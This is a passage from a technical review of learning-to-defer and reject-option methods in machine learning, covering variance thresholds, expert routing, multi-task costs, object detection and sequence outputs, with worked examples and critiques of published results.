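The threshold is a quantile of the estimated variances, so setting it requires only unlabelled records, and a hospital may have many thousands of them. With $N$ unlabelled records, the rejection rate differs from its target by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$ on average, whatever the distribution of patients. Capping the rejection rate also protects the decisions from one common error in the variance estimates. If the estimates are all 20 per cent too low, the patients keep the same order and the decisions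 don't change, whereas with a fixed penalty for each rejection the system would answer too often.

Averaging over nearest neighbours can give many patients exactly the same estimated variance, and a threshold at that value would keep or reject all of them together. Denis and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random number to each estimate.

They prove that the method approaches the best possible rule as the data grow, provided both regressions are consistent. They also show that for nearest neighbours, with $d$ input variables and $n$ labelled records, the part of the excess loss that comes from the predictor shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. With five inputs, halving that part takes about eleven times as many records. The part that comes from the variance shrinks more slowly if many patients lie close to the threshold.

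In experiments by Denis and colleagues on the Airfoil data, rejecting half the cases roughly halved the error of a random forest. On data about the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the error of a support vector machine (another standard regression method) didn't fall steadily as it rejected more cases. When they kept its predictions but took the variance estimates from a random forest, the error did fall steadily. The predictions had been adequate, but poor variance estimates had led the method to reject the wrong cases.

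Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the method to systems that predict a whole distribution of possible stays. They score such a prediction with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and the outcome. The best rule then thresholds a different measure of spread,

$$\int F(u)\,(1-F(u))\,du,$$

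where $F(u)$ is the probability of a stay of at most $u$ days. This equals half the expected difference between the stays of two random patients with the same record, so its unit is days. It can reverse the order that the variance gives. For the earlier record, where 91 per cent of patients stay 12 days and the rest stay 2 or 22, the variance is 9 and this measure is 0.86. For a patient equally likely to stay 10 days or 14, the variance is only 4 but the measure is 1. A system that may reject only one of them would reject the first under squared error and the second under this score.

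### Noisy targets and close decisions

Squared errors are much noisier targets than the stays themselves. If a patient's stay is normally distributed around the prediction with variance $\sigma^2$, a single squared error has mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma^2$, so its noise is larger than the quantity being estimated. Averaging over $m$ similar patients gives a standard error of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/m}$, so it takes 200 similar patients to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent of the variance.

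Rare large errors make it harder still. For the earlier record, where 9 per cent of patients are ten days off the prediction, the system should defer, because the expected loss is 6 if it defers and 9 if the predictor answers. But in a sample of 100 patients with this record, there is about a 19 per cent chance that six or fewer are ten days off. The predictor's estimated loss is then 6 or less, so the system lets the predictor answer, which raises the expected loss by 3 per patient.

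Surrogate training is affected by this noise too, because it uses the same recorded errors as weights. Decisions that the noise flips near the boundary add little to the loss, as noted earlier. The direct method's disadvantage is that it also fits differences in error that don't affect the decision. For example, an error model is trained to distinguish an expected error of 25 from one of 50, although both exceed a price of 4.

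For example, suppose three equally common groups have severity scores of 0, 1 and 2 and expected squared errors of 1, 2 and 35, and rejecting incurs a loss of 4. The least-squares line through these errors gives −4.3, 12.7 and 29.7, so the system rejects the middle group and incurs a loss of 4 instead of 2. A deferral rule with a linear score, trained with the logistic surrogate on the same three errors, gets all three decisions right, though its score for the middle group is only 0.04. A flexible error model would also get them right. The poor fit of a straight line may partly explain why the linear error model did so badly in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

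Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, take the uncertainty of the variance estimate into account. Their system answers only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the variance is at or above the price. In simplified form, it answers when

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)\le c\left(1-z\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is roughly the number of training records near $x$ and $z$ sets the strictness of the test. With a price of 4 and a 5 per cent test ($z=1.645$), the estimate must be below 2.68 if there are 50 nearby records, and below 0.71 if there are eight. With five or fewer the right side is negative, and the system rejects whatever the estimate. Setting $z=0$ gives back the plug-in rule.

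This protects against patients unlike any in the training data, for whom a low variance estimate is unreliable. Noskov and colleagues prove that for patients whose variance exceeds the price, the expected excess loss can shrink exponentially with the amount of nearby data, if the method averages over a small enough neighbourhood. But when the variance is below the price, the same caution can make the system turn away patients it could have handled. Noskov and colleagues justify this by saying that accepting a bad prediction is worse than rejecting a good one. The deferral loss doesn't include that asymmetry: at a price of 4, answering at a variance of 5 and rejecting at a variance of 3 both give an expected excess loss of 1. A hospital that wants the extra caution has in effect set its price too high.

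### Choosing training cases for people

De and colleagues also work with errors directly, but they start from individual training cases. Given a person's error $c(x_i,y_i)$ on each of them, the capped problem described earlier is to choose the set $S$ of cases for people and the linear model's weights $w$:

$$\min_{w,\;|S|\le n}\;\sum_{i\in S}c(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin S}\Big[(y_i-x_i^\top w)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\Big].$$

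The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, as in ordinary ridge regression. For any given set $S$, a formula gives the best weights, so the hard part is choosing $S$. The greedy algorithm starts with every case assigned to the model. At each step it tries handing over each remaining case, refitting the model each time, and keeps the transfer that lowers the total loss most. It stops after $n$ transfers.

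The approximation guarantee concerns the logarithm of the loss. Write $\ell_0$ for the loss when the model handles everything, $\ell^*$ for the lowest loss under the cap, and $\ell_G$ for the greedy result. Then

$$\log\frac{\ell_0}{\ell_G}\;\ge\;\frac{1-a}{2-a}\,\log\frac{\ell_0}{\ell^*},$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the problem departs from diminishing returns. (The printed theorem applies the fraction to $-\log\ell$ itself. That quantity is negative under the theorem's own conditions, so the greedy set would have to beat the best one. Read as a statement about improvement, the theorem makes sense.) In the most favourable case, $a=0$, the fraction is one half. If the best set would cut the loss from 1,000 to 10, the greedy set is then sure to cut it to 100 or less. As $a$ approaches 1 the guarantee vanishes.

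The conditions are demanding. If people's squared errors can be as large as half of $y^2$, then $\lambda$ must exceed the squared length of the longest input vector. A penalty that strong shrinks the fitted weights to less than half their unpenalised size along every principal direction of the data. The penalty can be weaker if people are more accurate.

The system doesn't know $y$ for a new patient, so it can't compute whether to hand the case over. De and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict from $x$ whether the greedy algorithm would have put a case in $S$. The noise described above makes this prediction harder. In one of their synthetic tests, outcomes scatter equally around a line for every input, so large errors occur by chance. The greedy algorithm still gives the extreme cases to people, but a classifier can't predict from $x$ which new cases will be extreme.

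They tested the method on about 25,000 tweets scored for hate speech and on three sets of roughly 400 eye images scored for disease. Individual annotators provided the human predictions for the tweets, while those for the images were simulated. The algorithm sent people the cases on which the model would have made its largest errors. One was an image with yellow spots, usually a sign of the disease in question but here due to diabetes. On the real data, the error stopped falling once people handled about 30 per cent of cases. In further tests where people were accurate on only some of the images, the error rose again when the system handed over more than that share.

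The greedy method beat four alternatives at most levels of human involvement. One alternative, which is close to no-rejection learning, fitted the linear model to all cases and then deferred those with the largest difference between model and human error. Its worse performance is evidence against the idea that fitting to all cases is always enough, though a linear model on 50 features is a case where weak realizability is likely to fail.

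### Experts whose errors change over time

So far the expected errors have been fixed functions of the input. But a forecaster that does well in ordinary weather may do badly in a heatwave, and an error model fitted to last year's records would not reflect the change. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still chooses the lowest estimated cost but updates the estimates after every round.

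The model describes the target and all the experts' forecasts together. A hidden shared state captures the variation that experts have in common, and each expert also has a private state. A hidden regime, such as calm or unsettled weather, determines how these states evolve and how noisy the forecasts are. Before consulting anyone, the system uses this model to compute each expert's expected squared error, taking into account the covariance between the expert's forecast and the target. It then adds the fee and chooses the option with the smallest total, which may be its own forecast.

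The method assumes a historical archive containing the target and every available expert's forecast for each date. It also assumes that, once in use, the system always receives the target afterwards but gets a forecast only from the expert it consulted. The model can still use that forecast to update its estimates of the others. Suppose two experts' forecasts each have a variance of 4 around the model's predictions, with a covariance of 3. If the first forecast is 2 degrees higher than predicted, the model raises its estimate of the second by 1.5 degrees and lowers the variance of that estimate from 4 to 1.75.

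Montreuil and colleagues tested the system on temperature series from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne. The four experts were simple regressions on past temperatures, so their fees were simulated. The system saw an expert's prediction only if it consulted that expert. They compared it with eight bandit methods, which learn each option's cost from feedback. The cost was the squared error, on a scale that compresses extreme temperatures, plus any fees.

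| Series | Fee | State-space system | Best bandit method | Rounds with a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.22 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 8 of 472 |
| Jena | 0 | 2.502 | 2.768 | all |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2.321 | 2.360 | all |

The gain is clear only on Jena, where it is 9.6 per cent. The other two margins are below 2 per cent, and each comes from a single stretch of one series. When Montreuil and colleagues varied the fee on Jena, the share of rounds with a consultation fell from 100 per cent with no fee to 60.6 per cent at a fee of 0.8 and zero at 6.4. The system had the lowest cost at every fee below 6.4, and at 6.4 it tied with the best bandit methods.

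The system never consults an expert just to learn about her. Replacing its choice with either of two randomised rules that do explore raised the cost on all three series, to 2.77 and 3.07 on Jena. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total excess cost over $T$ rounds can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ without exploration, but only under strong conditions. In one version, a candidate model must be exact and the targets must reveal whatever makes one expert better than another. In the other, the archive must be informative enough to rule out inaccurate models, and the remaining ones must be very close to the truth. If an expert who is not being consulted improves for reasons that affect neither the target nor the other forecasts, the system cannot detect the improvement from live feedback.

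## Outputs that combine a class and a number

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "dog" or "bicycle". If a small detector finds a dog and a bicycle and a larger one finds a bicycle and a person, we can't combine the names from the first list with the boxes from the second, because each name describes a particular box. The same detector has to supply both the names and the boxes, so the deferral rule needs a single loss that covers errors in both.

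Other pairs of outputs can be split between a model and an expert. A hospital could ask a model whether a patient will survive and a doctor how long the patient will stay. Ignoring fees, requiring one of them to answer both questions never lowers the best expected loss and often raises it. Suppose the model's expected losses are 0.1 for the class and 0.9 for the number, and the doctor's are 0.6 and 0.2. If one of them must answer both, the doctor is the better choice, with a total of 0.8. Using the model for the class and the doctor for the number reduces the total to 0.3.

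### One cost for two kinds of error

Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Learning-to-Defer for Multi-Task Learning*, add the two errors with weights. Montreuil and colleagues published a revised version in 2025, with a sharper bound and a test on object detection. In the notation used so far, the costs of the predictor and of expert $j$ are

$$c_0=\lambda_{\text{cls}}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L(f(x),t),\qquad c_j=\lambda_{\text{cls}}\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L(g_j,t)+\alpha_j.$$

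Here $y$ is the true class and $t$ the true number, $h$ and $f$ are the two parts of the predictor, and $m_j$ and $g_j$ are the expert's two answers. The best rule again picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the class and the number are independent given $x$, which is doubtful for death and length of stay. The best rule holds without this assumption, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

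Whether the predictor or the doctor answers can depend on the weights. For example, the predictor might get a given patient's class wrong 30 per cent of the time and be off by one day on average, while the doctor gets the class wrong 10 per cent of the time and is off by a day and a half on average. In this example, the doctor's time is free and $L$ is the absolute error.

| $\lambda_{\text{cls}}$ | Unit of stay | Predictor's cost | Doctor's cost | Who answers |
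|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days | 1.30 | 1.60 | Predictor |
| 5 | days | 2.50 | 2.00 | Doctor |
| 5 | hours | 25.5 | 36.5 | Predictor |
| 120 | hours | 60 | 48 | Doctor |

The doctor should answer when a class error counts for more than 2.5 days of error in the length of stay. Measuring the stay in hours without changing the weight on class errors reverses the decision, and multiplying that weight by 24 restores it.

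A weight can't undo a change of unit for the smooth L1 loss used in the hospital experiment, because it scales the loss on every error equally. In its usual form, this loss is $e^2/2$ when $|e|$ is below 1 and $|e|-1/2$ above. Measured in days, an error of three days has a loss of 2.5 and an error of half a day has a loss of 0.125, a ratio of 20. Measured in hours, the losses are 71.5 and 11.5, a ratio of about 6, so small errors matter relatively more.

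Adding the class error and the location error also gives partial credit to an output that gets only the class or only the location right. A perfectly placed box around a dog, labeled "cat", is penalized only for the class error, although the box may be useless to someone looking for the dog.

### What changes in the guarantee

Training uses the two-stage surrogate described earlier, with these combined costs in it. Each option $k$ has the weight $w_k$, the sum of the other options' costs. What Montreuil and colleagues add to the regression result is a bound that depends on expected costs instead of the largest possible ones:

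$$\Delta_{L_{\text{def}}}(h,f,r)+\mathcal{M}_{L_{\text{def}}}\le\big[\Delta_{c_0}(h,f)+\mathcal{M}_{c_0}\big]+W\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_S(r)+\mathcal{M}_S}{W}\right).$$

$W$ is the sum of the expected weights, which equals the number of experts times the total expected cost of all options. For the logistic loss, $\Gamma(t)$ is at most $\sqrt{2t}$, so the last term is at most $\sqrt{2W(\Delta_S+\mathcal{M}_S)}$. The earlier bound had $nB$ in place of $W$.

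The difference can be large. In the earlier example with costs of 9, 6 and 12, $W=54$ and the bound on the deferral excess is again 4.2. If errors of up to 60 days are possible, $nB$ is about 21,600 and the earlier bound rises to 85. In the theorem as printed, $W$ varies from patient to patient, but one can replace it with its average over patients because $W\,\Gamma(u/W)$ is jointly concave in $W$ and $u$.

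The theorem covers a family of losses that includes the logistic loss and $1-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of option $k$. For $1-p_k$, $\Gamma$ multiplies its argument by the number of options, so $W$ cancels and the bound does not depend on the size of the costs.

Montreuil and colleagues derive the lowest expected surrogate loss any rule can reach at a single input. For the logistic loss, it is $W$ times the entropy of the normalised weights $w_k/W$. For the loss $1-p_k$, it is $W$ minus the largest weight. With weights of 18, 21 and 15, $W$ is 54 and the second formula gives $54-21=33$. Averaging these minimum values over patients gives one of the two parts of the surrogate's minimizability gap, provided someone can estimate the expected costs.

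The general loss is $(1-p_k^{\nu-1})/(\nu-1)$, which becomes $1-p_k$ at $\nu=2$ and approaches the logistic loss as $\nu$ approaches 1. The published formula for the minimum loss is wrong when $\nu>2$, because the derivation yields a maximum instead. For $\nu=3$ and two options of weight 1, the formula gives 0.75, but putting nearly all the probability on one option brings the loss close to 0.5. The logistic loss and $1-p_k$ are unaffected.

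### A shared encoder

These predictors usually have a large encoder that turns the input into features, and two small heads that use those features to predict the class and the number. The first bracket of the bound then can't be split into a class term and a number term, because both heads depend on the same features.

For example, an encoder might have room for only one feature of the patient. If it keeps age, the class loss is 0.2 and the number loss is 1.5. If it keeps the diagnosis, they are 0.4 and 1.0. Two separate networks could reach a total loss of $0.2+1.0=1.2$, but a shared encoder can't get below 1.4. The bound measures the predictor's excess loss relative to 1.4, so a predictor with zero excess may still have a higher loss than two separate networks.

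The better feature also depends on the weights. If class errors count three times as much, age gives $0.6+1.5=2.1$ and the diagnosis gives $1.2+1.0=2.2$. A hospital that changes its weights after the first stage can retrain the deferral rule, but the encoder stays fitted to the old weights.

### Predicting death and length of stay

The hospital test uses MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from critical care patients. The predictor estimates whether a patient will die during the next hospital visit and how long the current one lasts. Its inputs are the diagnoses and procedures from the current visit, so it can't predict the length of stay on arrival, when a ward would need the forecast. Montreuil and colleagues removed most of the survivors so that death and survival were about equally common, which left 5,995 records, and trained on 80 per cent of them.

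Both experts are simulated. A clustering algorithm divides the patients into six groups by their inputs, and each expert is assigned three groups, one of which they share. An expert predicts both the outcome and the length of stay correctly for patients in its groups. For all other patients, it gives the wrong outcome and a random length of stay. The experts' accuracies, 39.7 and 46.2 per cent, are therefore roughly the shares of patients in their groups. There is no penalty for consulting them.

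The test compares three deferral rules. The first uses the 2023 method of Mao and colleagues and is based only on class errors. The second uses their 2024 regression method and is based only on the number. The third uses the combined cost. The last column gives the equally weighted sum of the error rate and the smooth L1 loss.

| System | Accuracy | Smooth L1 loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 60.0% | 1.45 | 1.85 |
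| Class errors only | 71.3% | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| Number only | 50.7% | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Combined cost | 70.0% | 1.28 | 1.58 |

The combined rule is second on each measure and best on their sum. It stays the best of the three as long as a class error is worth between about 0.5 and 13 units of smooth L1 loss, so its ranking doesn't depend on weighting the two equally. Its accuracy is 1.3 points lower than the class-only rule's, a difference of about 16 of the 1,199 test patients.

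But taking the outcome from the class-only system and the stay from the number-only system would give $0.287+1.18=1.47$, which is lower than the combined rule's 1.58. The combined rule is better only if the same agent must answer both questions, and Montreuil and colleagues say the two tasks can be treated independently.

Ignoring the class can lower accuracy. The number-only rule is less accurate than the predictor and no more accurate than predicting survival for everyone. It must have replaced some correct predictions with wrong ones, which can happen only when it consults an expert on a case outside that expert's groups. The experiment probably exaggerates this drop in accuracy, because real doctors aren't always wrong outside their specialty.

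The 2024 version also includes a test with a single expert who is always right but charges a fee. All of the improvement came from how many patients the system deferred, since deferring the same share at random would have done about as well. At a fee of 0.7, the system deferred 51 per cent of patients and reached an accuracy of 79 per cent and a loss of 0.72. Deferring a random 51 per cent would have given an accuracy of about 80 per cent and a loss of about 0.71. At a fee of 0.3, the system deferred 84 per cent, with an accuracy of 92 per cent and a loss of 0.22, compared with 94 per cent and 0.23 for deferring the same share at random.

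The choice of patients did matter with the two specialised experts. In the 2024 version, the system kept 53 per cent of patients, sent 10 and 37 per cent to the two experts, and reached 71 per cent accuracy. Assigning patients at random in the same proportions would have given an accuracy of about 53 per cent. The rule evidently learned to recognise the experts' groups, which the clustering had built from the inputs, but not the patients on whom the predictor was likely to fail. Recognising those patients matters more when an expert is accurate on all patients and expensive.

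The test with the perfect expert also shows that the training objective was on a different scale from the reported losses. At a fee of 1 the system never deferred, yet the predictor's reported error and loss add up to 1.85, so with equal weights deferring would have lowered the total by 0.85 per patient on average. The sums in the table can therefore be used to compare the systems, but they are not the objective that training minimised.

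*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) provides newer evidence from real readers. It trains a deferral rule for a fixed chest X-ray model, using recorded human readings of the same images. The rule has a third option of deferring to a person and showing them the model's output. It outperformed ordinary two-stage deferral, the model alone, and human readers with or without the model's help. The X-ray labels have no numerical part, so combined costs have not yet been tested with real experts.

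### Choosing a detector for each photograph

The second experiment uses Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with objects from 20 everyday classes. The predictor and both experts are versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector. The rule chooses one of the three for the whole photograph, since a photograph may contain several objects.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, one pools the detector's boxes from all the photographs and ranks them by confidence. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true object enough. At each correct box, one computes the share of correct boxes among those ranked at or above it. Average precision is essentially the mean of these shares over all the true objects, with zero for any object the detector missed, and mAP is the mean of average precision over classes. The predictor scores 39.5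 per cent and the experts 43.3 and 52.8 per cent.

Montreuil and colleagues write the cost of an answer as its mAP. Higher mAP is better, so minimising that cost would favour the worst detector. They don't define the quantity they minimised, but the results fit a cost of 1 minus mAP. The strongest detector's cost would then be 0.133 lower than the predictor's, and the system shifts from mostly using one to mostly using the other at fees between 0.10 and 0.15.

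| Fee for strongest detector | Predictor's share | Middle detector's share | Strongest detector's share | mAP | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 0% | 92.7% | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.15 | 68.1% | 19.7% | 12.2% | 44.2 | 41.9 |
| 0.20 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 40.1 | 39.6 |
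| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 39.5 | 39.5 |

The last column averages the three detectors' scores in the same proportions, as a rough guide to what random assignment would achieve. The learned rule beats this average by up to 2.7 points, so it picks out photographs on which a better detector helps. However, no mixture beats the strongest detector alone, so the system saves fees here but the detectors don't make up for one another's weaknesses.

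The system no longer uses the strongest detector at a fee of 0.20, so raising that fee further shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. But the middle detector's share still falls from 22.5 to 1.9 per cent. Either the middle detector's fee also rose, or the learned rule was not close to the best one.

### From a score for the data set to a cost per photograph

A deferral loss averages per-photograph costs, whereas mAP depends on how boxes from different photographs rank against each other. Suppose two photographs contain one dog each. In the first, a detector returns only the correct box, with a confidence of 0.9. In the second, it returns the correct box at 0.4 and a false one at 0.3. Average precision is perfect for each photograph and for the pair. If a less confident detector handles the first photograph and returns the same correct box at 0.2, each photograph still has a perfect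 score. But the false box now ranks above a correct one, so the average precision for the pair falls to $(1+2/3)/2=0.83$.

This especially affects a system that mixes detectors, because their confidence scales may differ. It also undermines the argument for the best rule, which assumed that the choice for one input doesn't affect the cost of another. The consistency bound still holds for the average cost per photograph, but a rule that minimises this average may not have the best mAP.

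Another difficulty is that average precision for cats is undefined on a photograph without cats, so a cost per photograph needs a rule for false "cat" boxes. If the rule ignores them, they don't add to the detector's cost, even though they would lower its score on the data set.

An average over photographs also gives rare classes less weight than mAP does, because it counts every photograph equally. If the data contain 10 sofas and 1,000 people, finding one more sofa raises the share of sofas found by 10 percentage points, while finding one more person raises the share of people found by only 0.1 points. Since mAP gives both classes equal weight, it strongly rewards sending photographs of sofas to a detector that is good at finding them.

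## Deferring a whole sequence

The words of a sentence depend on one another, as do the name and box of a detected object. The simplest approach is therefore to treat a sequence as one answer, which the system either keeps or replaces entirely with the expert's. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, define the general task, structured prediction, as making several interrelated predictions at once, and note that some mistakes are usually worse than others. The number of possible outputs also grows exponentially with length, so a 20-word sentence with ten possible tags per word has $10^{20}$ possible taggings.

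The deferral rule only needs a cost for the predictor's answer and for each expert's, so it doesn't have to handle that number. The loss $L$ could be exact match (0 if every token is right and 1 otherwise), the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, or 1 minus ROUGE, a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. If the predictor is already trained, the two-stage surrogate and its guarantee apply unchanged. One agent is also responsible for the whole answer, which helps when someone has to explain a mistake.

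### Three losses for one sentence

The sentence "The old man the boats" means that old people crew the boats, so "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb. Suppose the predictor tags "old" as an adjective and "man" as a noun. The expert makes the same mistake with "old" but correctly tags "man" as a verb, and both tag the other three words correctly. The last loss in the table suits a program that only needs to find the verb.

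| Loss | Predictor | Expert | Break-even base cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of wrong tags | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Verb missed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a base cost of 0.1, the system should keep the predictor's tags under exact match and defer under the other two losses. At 0.3, it should defer only under the loss that counts just the verb's tag.

Exact-match loss also understates the expert's advantage on long sequences. Suppose the predictor gets each token wrong with probability 0.02 and the expert with probability 0.01, independently. Over 20 tokens, their exact-match losses are 0.33 and 0.18, so deferring reduces the loss by 0.15. Over 500 tokens, nearly every answer from either contains a mistake, and deferring reduces the loss by less than 0.01. With a deferral penalty between 0.01 and 0.15, a system trained on exact match would defer on the short texts but not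 on the long ones, where the expert would prevent the most errors.

### Rejecting edited sentences

*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) studies accepting or rejecting whole sentences in decontextualization. In this task, a model edits a sentence from a passage so that readers can understand it on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. Each sentence has many correct edits, since putting a correct one into the passive voice gives another. Training the predictor and rejector jointly would require judging the outputs of every predictor tried during training, but a single reference edit isn't enough to tell whether a different edit is also correct.

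They therefore kept the predictor fixed, using a large language model called MT5 XXL, and judged 2,000 of its edits by hand, finding 11 per cent wrong. They accepted another 38 per cent that relied on the page's title for information missing from the paragraph. These labels apply only to that predictor, so a different one would need new labels.

Rejecting an edit has a fixed price $c$. The rule reads the edit as well as the original passage, so the predictor has to run even when the system rejects its output. With $a=1$ for an acceptable edit and $a=-1$ for a wrong one, the surrogate is

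$$e^{\frac{s}{2}(r-a)}+c\,e^{-tr},$$

where $s$ and $t$ are positive constants. If an edit is acceptable with probability $\eta$, the system should keep it when $\eta>1-c$. The slope of the expected surrogate at $r=0$ is

$$\frac{s}{2}\Big[\eta e^{-s/2}+(1-\eta)e^{s/2}\Big]-ct,$$

and the minimum lies at a positive $r$ exactly when this slope is negative. Setting the slope to zero at $\eta=1-c$ gives the required value of $t$:

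$$t=\frac{s}{2c}\Big[(1-c)e^{-s/2}+c\,e^{s/2}\Big].$$

For $c=0.05$ and $s=4$, the value used in the experiments, $t$ is about 19.9. With $t=2$, the slope would be positive for every $\eta$, and the rule would reject even edits certain to be right.

Mohri and colleagues prove that, with the correct $t$, the excess rejection loss is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The constant is 0.64 in this example, so a surrogate excess of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.064. This guarantee is weak because rejecting everything has a loss of only 0.05.

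The experiments used another large language model as the deferral rule. It was trained on 1,500 of the labelled edits and tested on the other 500, with four different splits. The average loss in the table is calculated from the reported rates.

| Price of rejecting | Edits kept | Errors among kept edits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91.2% | 6.2% | 0.065 |
| 0.07 | 90.6% | 5.5% | 0.056 |
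| 0.05 | 88.1% | 5.1% | 0.051 |
| 0.04 | 86.3% | 4.7% | 0.046 |
| 0.03 | 62.1% | 3.1% | 0.031 |

At an error rate of about 5.1 per cent, the system kept 88 per cent of the edits. A classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy kept about 64 per cent, and a perfect rule would have kept 94 per cent. (The discussion in the paper pairs the 5.1 per cent error with the 90.6 per cent from the row above.)

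The results look weaker when measured by the loss that the surrogate stands in for. At rejection penalties of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, rejecting everything would have done at least as well on average, though the differences are within the variation between splits. At 0.02, the rule did slightly better than rejecting everything. The surrogate ranked edits well, and changing the penalty was a useful way to trade errors against coverage. But someone whose actual loss from a rejection is 0.04 would have gained nothing from this rule.

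This is rejection, since nobody supplies another edit. With a human editor as the expert, one would also have to judge her edits. If she were equally reliable on every sentence, $c$ could be her error rate plus her fee.

### Choosing a model for a question

In extractive question answering, a model answers by returning the start and end positions of a stretch of a given passage. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) measure an answer's error as the number of wrong endpoints (0, 1 or 2) and add a penalty for consulting an expert.

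They report exact match, which can favour a different agent than the average number of wrong endpoints does. Suppose one agent gets both endpoints wrong in 20 per cent of cases and both right in the rest. Another gets only the start wrong in 15 per cent and only the end wrong in another 15 per cent. The second agent has fewer wrong endpoints on average (0.3 against 0.4) but fewer exact answers (70 per cent against 80). The two-stage method accepts any list of costs, so one could train on exact match directly.

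Their method learns one set of scores for the start of the answer and another for the end. Using different agents for the two could produce an answer that ends before it starts, so the system adds each agent's two scores and picks the agent with the highest total. Montreuil and colleagues state that this choice approaches the best one as the training data grow, but the rule can fail to pick the best agent even when the surrogate loss is exactly minimized.

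For example, suppose the predictor's expected costs are 0.10 for the start and 0.50 for the end, and the expert's are 0.25 for each, including fees. The expert is better because its total cost is 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the predictor. With two agents, cross-entropy gives each a probability proportional to the other's cost. The predictor gets 0.71 for the start and 0.33 for the end, and the expert gets 0.29 and 0.67. The scores are logarithms of these probabilities, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.24 for the predictor and 0.19 for the expert. The system therefore picks the predictor, even though the expert has the lower total cost. Adding the start and end costs before training and learning a single set of scores would avoid this error, and the earlier two-stage theorem would apply again.

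In the experiments' scenario, a phone runs a small general-purpose language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and can send questions to two specialised models elsewhere. The table gives the models' results on SQuADv1, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with a larger Llama model for comparison.

| Model | Exact match | Billions of operations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (predictor) | 49.9% | 374 |
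| ALBERT-Base (expert) | 84.2% | 33 |
| ALBERT-XXL (expert) | 89.4% | 928 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 2,680 |

The deferral rule had a lower deferral loss than random assignment at every fee tested. Montreuil and colleagues also report that the system was at least four times as efficient as Llama-3-8B. This is weak evidence for the rule, because sending every question to ALBERT-Base would use about an eightieth of Llama-3-8B's computation and get more answers right. ALBERT-Base also uses less computation than the predictor, so keeping questions on the phone makes sense only if contacting another machine is a large burden. The researchers chose Llama for the phone because the ALBERT models can't handle general requests.

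In another test, ALBERT-Base was the predictor and ALBERT-XXL was the only expert. With no fee, the rule and three existing routing methods all scored 84.2 per cent, the same as ALBERT-Base alone, although always deferring to the expert would have scored 89.4 per cent. With fees, the rule had the best ratio of exact match to cost. But a system can raise that ratio without limit by hardly ever deferring, so the ratio is a poor substitute for the deferral loss.

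### Newer guarantees for generated text

Later consistency results cover generated text mainly because they allow general costs. For example, the 2026 theorem of Montreuil and colleagues on expert-conditional advice allows 1 minus ROUGE as a cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the source of the corrected two-stage weights, names text generation as a critical use, but its tests were on images. Its proof of realizable consistency for several experts could cover exact match if there are no fees and at most one agent is right, but it could not cover ROUGE. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) covers direct routing and cascades, which pass a case from one model to the next, but only for classification.

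### A surrogate for the predictor

All of this assumes that the predictor is already trained. Exact match and ROUGE, unlike squared error, have zero gradient almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the model's weights usually doesn't change the returned sequence. Joint training therefore requires a separate surrogate loss for the predictor.

Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but it doesn't take the task's loss into account. Suppose each of two words is a noun or a verb, and the correct tags are noun–noun with probability 0.4, noun–verb with probability 0.3 and verb–verb with probability 0.3. Cross-entropy on whole sequences favors predicting the most probable sequence, noun–noun, which gets 45% of the tags wrong on average. Predicting noun–verb gets 35% wrong, the lowest possible average, because the first word is probably a noun and the second is probably a verb.

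Several older methods do include the task's loss. Yet Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees*, prove that the losses behind four well-known ones (StructSVM, max-margin Markov networks, conditional random fields and StructBoost) are not Bayes-consistent. Consistent alternatives existed before, including a quadratic loss from Osokin and colleagues and the method of *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020). Mao and colleagues add several families with $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds. One member is the structured logistic loss,

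$$-\sum_{y'}\big(1-L(y',y)\big)\log p(y'\mid x),$$

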